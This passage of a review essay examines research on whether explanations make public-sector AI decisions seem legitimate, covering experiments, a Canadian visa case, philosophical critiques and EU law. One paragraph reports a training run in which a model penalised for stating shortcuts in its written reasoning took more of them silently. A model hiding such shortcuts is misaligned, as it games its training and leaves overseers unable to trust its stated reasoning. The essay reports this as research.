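| Refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Factors | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Factors and ranking | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Factors, ranking and counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 |

Both ratings rose at every step, though not every increase was statistically significant. The comparison with the first group is flawed because only the other three groups learned that a computer had made the decision. If people trust computers less, the explanations helped more than the table shows.

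The results hint at a drawback to giving people more information. More information made people feel better informed, and people who felt better informed trusted the system more, which gave a positive effect of 0.29 in the researchers' statistical model. The remaining direct effect of information on trust was slightly negative, at −0.09, leaving a total of 0.20. Participants' comments suggest that some were troubled by what the information revealed rather than by how much of it there was. The list of factors included gender and marital status, and some people assumed that including gender meant discrimination. Several felt better when they learned that gender was the least important factor.

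None of this tests overload as the de Fine Lichts described it. Schoeffer and colleagues deliberately kept the explanations short to avoid the problem, and acknowledged that adding more and more explanations unsystematically would probably have bad effects. The participants were also young, averaging under 26, and were judging a private lender. The study does show that people can want considerably more than a bare reason. Even in the group with the most information, 22% asked for more. One participant who had read a counterfactual explanation wrote, "Why would a rural area be more easily accepted?"

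### Explaining a school closure after the decision

Jenny de Fine Licht later studied reasons given after a decision, though not in connection with AI. In *It's Not Over When It's Over?*, De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022) asked Swedish adults to react to the closure of a fictional school. In one experiment, 2,911 people read that a school in their municipality was closing, and half were told that a friend had a child there. In the other, 3,704 people imagined that their own child went to the school.

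Participants first gave their immediate reaction to the closure. They then read an account that varied in whether the decision-makers announced the closure directly to the families, whether they explained it in terms of its benefits, such as better teaching, and whether parents could influence how the municipality carried it out, for instance by helping to plan school transport. The accounts also varied in whether parents had had a say before the decision. Participants rated how far they accepted the process and the decision, and how much they trusted the decision-makers. Together, these ratings are much closer to perceived legitimacy than the single ratings in most of the AI experiments.

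*Det är inte över förrän det är över* (2023), the researchers' Swedish summary, reported clear support for their hypotheses in the experiment with imagined parents. Announcing the closure directly, explaining it and letting parents influence what followed all had positive effects, with or without a prior dialogue. This supports the 2020 article's view that a public body can gain from explaining its decisions even when it did little to involve people earlier.

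People were more positive when they were given an explanation, and when the earlier process had included a dialogue with parents. Neither made the other unnecessary. The researchers observed that local politicians often fail to explain such decisions at all and simply refer to earlier inquiries or insist that the process is over, which is rather like citing the "applicable regulations".

### Legitimacy, control and the earlier phases

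Most of the AI experiments measured trust or fairness, which are not the same as perceived legitimacy. In Henning and Langenbach's data, ratings of the outcome and of the treatment correlated at 0.88, which suggests that participants hardly distinguished a fair procedure from a fair result. Someone can also think a refusal is fair without accepting that a computer should have made the decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich that did measure legitimacy. Participants consistently regarded fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate, but were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers.

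Trust can even rise while people feel they are losing control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in the United Kingdom stories about AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Stories that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but reduced participants' sense of control, which a measure of trust alone would have missed. When the stories emphasised that people could not assess or challenge the AI's decisions, or that the government could no longer do without it, trust and perceived control both fell sharply.

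The de Fine Lichts argue that published code would make people feel less in control. These findings confirm that people dislike a system nobody can assess or challenge, but they do not establish whether publishing the code would ease or worsen this feeling, or whether a short explanation would be enough to remove it.

Vignettes also leave out what happens when people have to live with a system. In *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2024) had participants in a Munich laboratory play a repeated game in communities of four. In each round, one player could send up to 10 units of money to another. The amount doubled, and the second player decided how much to return. In two of the three versions, a scoring system graded players from A to E on how fairly they returned money. Players in the opaque version knew only the grades, while those in the transparent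 version also saw the numerical score behind their own grade and the range of scores for each grade.

The analysis covered 148 people, mostly students. Players regarded the transparent system as more just and more legitimate, and sent each other more money (7.9 units on average, against 6.4). But they also treated players with low grades more harshly. A partner with a C received 6.7 units less than one with an A in the transparent version, and 3.5 units less in the opaque one. In this experiment, explaining how the system worked made it seem more legitimate even without reasons for individual decisions, a result one would not expect from the 2020 article. This does not show that a system that penalises people so heavily deserves more legitimacy.

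None of these experiments showed people a council's debate about what an AI should aim for, or programmers' discussions of how accurate it should be. The loan study's list of factors, which drew strong objections, comes closest, because choosing the data is part of the goal-setting phase. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, suggests that opening such a debate could also help. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display presented these alongside predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 people, using the display increased perceived legitimacy and trust, although every participant encountered decisions that went against their own preferences. However, personal stories are more sympathetic than political bargaining, and the AI was helping people understand one another rather than justifying its own decision.

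Openness may also change what agencies do. In her doctoral thesis, described in Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, Nieuwenhuizen found that public organisations often improve their algorithms when they have to disclose how they use them, which can increase trust indirectly. The experiments on explanations would miss this effect, because the researchers gave every group the same algorithm and changed only what people learned about it.

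## How the article has been used and criticised

Besides Nieuwenhuizen's team, others have cited the article for various claims, some only loosely connected with its main argument. Several of the most relevant criticisms come from people who do not mention it.

### Citations and uses

In *Factors Influencing Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2023) surveyed the 148 people who had played the Munich trust game. They drew on the article, along with research on courts and the police, to model what makes a scoring system seem legitimate. They cite the article for the claims that transparency should in principle make automated decisions more legitimate, that it can disillusion people who see how decisions are really made, and that justifications are a limited form of transparency which may raise perceived legitimacy.

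Players in the transparent version, who could see the score behind their grade, rated the system's legitimacy at 3.78 out of 5, against 3.50 in the opaque version (p = 0.042, one-sided). In the opaque version, players who liked how things had gone for them tended to think the procedure just (a coefficient of 0.81 in the researchers' model), but this link was weak and not statistically significant in the transparent version (0.19). People who do badly under a system may therefore still think it fair if they can see how it works.

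Loefflad and colleagues take their results as support for the article's view of justifications, because information about how a score works may act as a justification. This reading is generous, since the information gave players only part of a justification. A player with 968 points could see that she had a C because her score was below 970, which resembles the rule and the fact in the example of the refused loan, but nobody told her why the limit was 970. The researchers themselves describe information about how the score works as "process transparency". No group received reasons without this information, so the survey cannot separate the effects of the two.

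The survey also suggests a possible drawback of transparency. Players in the two versions felt about equally controlled by the system. In the transparent version, those who felt more controlled said they would return less money in another game (−0.35), but in the opaque version there was almost no such relationship (−0.04). These are associations among about 100 people, and the model cannot establish causation.

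Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, cite the article only in passing, once on justifications and once for the idea that explanations help people exercise a right to understand public AI. The second citation stretches the article a little, since the article's argument is about what people will accept, not what they have a right to know. Their study is more relevant to the article than either citation suggests. They interviewed 24 people, recruited from a job agency and a block of flats where mainly retirees live. Each person could ask questions about an AI system in two 15-minute rounds before deciding whether it should go into use.

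The two systems were a health wristband for older people and an Austrian algorithm for predicting whether job-seekers would find work, which the employment agency piloted but never put into regular use. In an earlier study of the algorithm, *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) noted that it counted caring duties only for women.

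Participants who thought a system was risky wanted to know why anyone intended to use it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. This supports the de Fine Lichts' view that public bodies should explain the goals they chose as well as individual results. Explaining those goals honestly may be hard, though, because an institution's true purpose often emerges in private deliberations, and the institution may deliberately obscure it.

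The answers changed many people's opinions of the employment algorithm, but in no consistent direction. One participant learned that the "regional labour market" factor was partly a stand-in for where someone lived, and called this "quite discriminatory". Opinions of the wristband hardly changed. There were too few participants to show how common any of these reactions are, but the interviews suggest that an informative explanation can lower people's opinion of a system as well as raise it.

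### Canada's visa triage system

Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort overseas applications for temporary resident visas. The algorithm can automatically find an applicant eligible, and an officer then checks whether the person is admissible. According to the department, only officers can refuse an application.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares official documents about the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. It cites the de Fine Lichts once, for the claim that algorithms often shift discretion to other people and stages instead of removing it. The case also shows what can happen when a public body discloses a good deal about its process but gives applicants only generic reasons, although the citation does not concern explanations.

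The department's published impact assessment has 65 questions about risk, but only nine ask for a long answer. It refers to bias tests, audit trails and change logs, many of which are not public. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model, a decision tree, and praised its transparency. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

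Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. They closely studied the three groups of posts they linked specifically to these visas, which made up about 5% of the total. The applicants discussed refusals and delays, and tried to work out from one another's experiences what the department wanted, but they rarely discussed the algorithm.

| | Official documents | Applicants on Reddit |
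|---|---|---|
| How decisions are made | An interpretable model that outside experts have reviewed | Guesses about how much money, or what family ties, would be enough |
| Equal treatment | The same rules for everyone, with bias testing that concentrates on gender | Questions about whether nationality or a US visa makes a difference |
| Effects on applicants | Moderate and reversible overall, with "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms | Worries about jobs, weddings and parents' visits while they wait |

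One user described a friend who had applied for a visa to change planes in Canada. The friend had a layover of about four hours and C$1,500 for the stay. The refusal letter cited the regulation that visitors must leave at the end of their stay, and said that the friend's finances were insufficient. The user asked, "Is this not enough?"

The case supports the de Fine Lichts' doubts about transparency in process. Information about how the department built and checked its model satisfied expert reviewers but was of little use to applicants. However, the friend did receive reasons. The letter named a rule and a ground for refusal, but did not state how much money would have been enough, which the imagined bank does tell its customer. Whether reasons help depends heavily on how specific they are, and the vague reasons here came from a process in which officers make every refusal.

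Vague reasons did not stop people trying to game the system either. Users advised one another to show that they owned property and to avoid any hint that they might want to immigrate later. Das and colleagues warn that such guesswork may encourage people to misrepresent their circumstances, which would give officers more to check and delay later applicants. The study did not measure perceived legitimacy, and Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants. Many of the users wanted to understand a refusal so that they could apply again, and did not dispute the department's right to refuse.

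### Are acceptable reasons enough?

The de Fine Lichts ask what makes people accept a decision, whereas political philosophers more often ask what entitles a public body to make it. In 2024, Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari argued that machine learning may undermine this entitlement. They mention the 2020 article only as earlier work on perceived legitimacy. According to Abiri's summary of their argument in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), a decision fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy if the authority cannot connect it to the relevant facts and rules in a way accessible to those affected.

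For example, the police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because speeding drivers often own the same kind of car as hers. Machine learning tends to produce the second kind of reason, because it classifies people by their resemblance to past cases. The bank's explanation has the same weakness, since the 30% default rate describes other borrowers, who may be nothing like the customer.

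The de Fine Lichts could reply that public bodies have always made general rules on the basis of statistics. A minimum amount of collateral is such a rule, and once it exists, whether the customer meets it is a fact about her. This reply is good when an accountable body has chosen the rule and can defend it, but weaker when the "rule" is just a pattern that a model found in old data. Beckman and his co-authors would still allow machine learning within institutions that are themselves public and based on reasons, provided that the decision to introduce it is open to scrutiny and that appeals are not automated as well. The de Fine Lichts partly meet these conditions by including a clerk who can start an appeal.

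The philosopher Seth Lazar challenges the idea that a justification is enough, though he does not mention the article. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he argues that people who govern others must use their power for good ends, follow proper procedures and have the right to decide. A "mere justification" shows only why a decision was permissible, not how the decision-makers reached it or who authorised them.

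Lazar imagines a town whose computer secretly selects 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record. If one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you can't know whether to obey. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority but failed. For the same reason, he thinks governments owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, not only to the person a decision affects.

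He also discusses Robodebt, an automated system that sent thousands of Australians notices to repay welfare benefits. It averaged people's incomes, which it should not have done. A person could receive a clearly worded notice from such a system without suspecting that the rule behind it was improper. To discover that, somebody has to know which rules and data the system uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, and who authorised its designers.

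In practice, Lazar's position overlaps a good deal with the de Fine Lichts'. Both hold that the public does not need a technical account of a model's inner workings. Where openness would help people game a system, Lazar would give the explanation to elected representatives instead. The de Fine Lichts want public bodies to justify their goals and systems as well as individual results, and to name who is accountable.

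Lazar and the de Fine Lichts still differ about what makes an explanation adequate. The de Fine Lichts want an explanation that leads people to regard the decision as legitimate, while Lazar wants one that would let a reasonably competent citizen find out if it was illegitimate. A reassuring explanation of an improper rule could meet the first standard but not the second.

Abiri shares the de Fine Lichts' interest in what the public believes, but doubts that good explanations can make up for a lack of authority. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts and publishes its reasons. Those reasons may persuade people that Meta applies its rules fairly, but they don't explain why Meta should make rules for so much of public debate. A government agency can usually justify its authority better, unless it has let a software supplier make the important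 choices.

### When people dispute the decision itself

de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022), in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, doubt that explanations will produce trust when people already disagree about what the government is doing. Their paper, from Delft University of Technology, does not cite the 2020 article. They classify decisions by how politicised they are and how much impact they have. When both are high, they expect that people "will always find an argument for their distrust".

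One of their cases is SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data from several public databases to detect fraud and flagged whole neighbourhoods as suspicious. The Dutch public did not object to catching fraudsters, but many people objected to a system that could place anybody under suspicion. Explaining why SyRI had selected a neighbourhood would not answer that objection. In another case, critics feared that an algorithm for sorting British visa applications would fast-track white people. The explanation for how each application was sorted could be reasonable even if the overall pattern was unacceptable.

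This seriously limits what reasons can achieve, but the three cases in the paper are weak evidence that good explanations fail. De Bruijn and colleagues chose them to illustrate failure, and describe all three systems as black boxes. The Swedish experiment on school closures is more encouraging because explanations did help, though its participants faced no organised campaign against the decision.

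De Bruijn and colleagues' first remedy is to explain the decision instead of the AI, which is very close to the de Fine Lichts' advice. A judge who has seen a computer's estimate that a defendant will reoffend must still give grounds for the verdict, and the estimate alone is not enough. De Bruijn and colleagues think this duty may also encourage judges to examine the algorithm critically.

De Bruijn and colleagues also propose remedies that go further than the 2020 article. They would negotiate with interested groups about which facts an algorithm may consider, explain how its designers reached their choices, and give independent bodies the power to audit it. Negotiation would bring outsiders into the goal-setting phase, where the de Fine Lichts worry about the effects of an audience. But it need not be public, and people who helped choose the goals may be more willing to accept the reasons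 later. De Bruijn and colleagues did not test any of these remedies.

### Bad decisions and false reasons

If explanations make people more willing to accept decisions, they can also make them more willing to accept bad ones. Even an empty reference to "applicable regulations" raised fairness ratings in Henning and Langenbach's experiment. An agency could test different refusal letters and keep whichever led to the fewest appeals, without improving its decisions.

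The de Fine Lichts have a partial answer, since they assume that accountability mechanisms exist and they support access for auditors. Honest explanations can also provoke objections, as the Austrian algorithm's "regional labour market" factor did, so an agency that only wants acceptance has a reason to leave such details out.

Another problem is that the reasons given to the public may be false. The de Fine Lichts want public bodies to explain why an AI reached its result without opening the process to the public, but a plausible false reason could produce as much perceived legitimacy as the true one. They answer the concern about window-dressing by saying that giving reasons reminds officials whom they serve, but this does not apply to a computer program. De Bruijn and colleagues note that someone can describe a convincing causal link between a person's data and a result even if the algorithm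 did not use that link. They think only regular audits could establish whether it did.

This difficulty remains with AI systems that write out their reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google was not studying explanations for the public, so any lesson for the 2020 article is an inference. But an agency that trained a model to produce explanations people accept might likewise get explanations that omit whatever people dislike.

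Some explanations are easier to check than others. If a bank tells a customer that another €100 in collateral would have changed the result, an auditor can run the model again with the higher figure. No test this simple can show whether a fluent paragraph about the customer's finances describes what determined the result.

### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it did not.

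In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice settled much of the question of what explanation people can demand for automated decisions. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving them a complex formula is not enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result may be. The court, like the de Fine Lichts, preferred an intelligible explanation to a technical one, but it was interpreting a legal right, which requires an explanation to be true as well as convincing.

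The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many decisions that a human makes with help from AI. When an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, people have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as employment and public benefits.

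### Karl de Fine Licht's later work on value conflicts

In *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (2025), Karl de Fine Licht addresses a different problem, which arises when a public body wants an AI system that is accurate, efficient, lawful and easy to explain, but no available system is all four. He distinguishes conflicts between practical criteria like these from conflicts between fundamental democratic values.

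For the practical criteria, he uses tools from decision theory to eliminate clearly inferior options. Suppose an agency is comparing three systems. It can reject one that is less accurate than another, harder to explain and no better in any other way, without deciding how much accuracy matters. If people disagree about the exact weights, the agency can still reject a system that is worse under every reasonable weighting. This may leave two systems, one more accurate and the other easier to explain, that the agency cannot choose between by calculation.

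He argues that the decision needs fair deliberation when fundamental values conflict. He applies the framework to a decision-support system at the Swedish Public Employment Service, where efficiency, explainability and legality conflict.

The 2020 article was about how to make decisions seem legitimate, while the later framework is about how to make them justifiable. The framework also treats explainability as one aim among several, and an agency might properly give up some of it for greater accuracy. In 2020, the de Fine Lichts asked for an analysis of which reasons a democratic government may use to justify its decisions. The framework provides a procedure for reaching defensible reasons instead of a list of them.

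It also makes the goal-setting phase more important. This is compatible with the earlier article's doubts about public meetings, because fair deliberation does not necessarily require an audience. But people who lose out need to know which values the agency put first and have a chance to challenge that choice. A letter explaining why one applicant was €100 short would provide neither.
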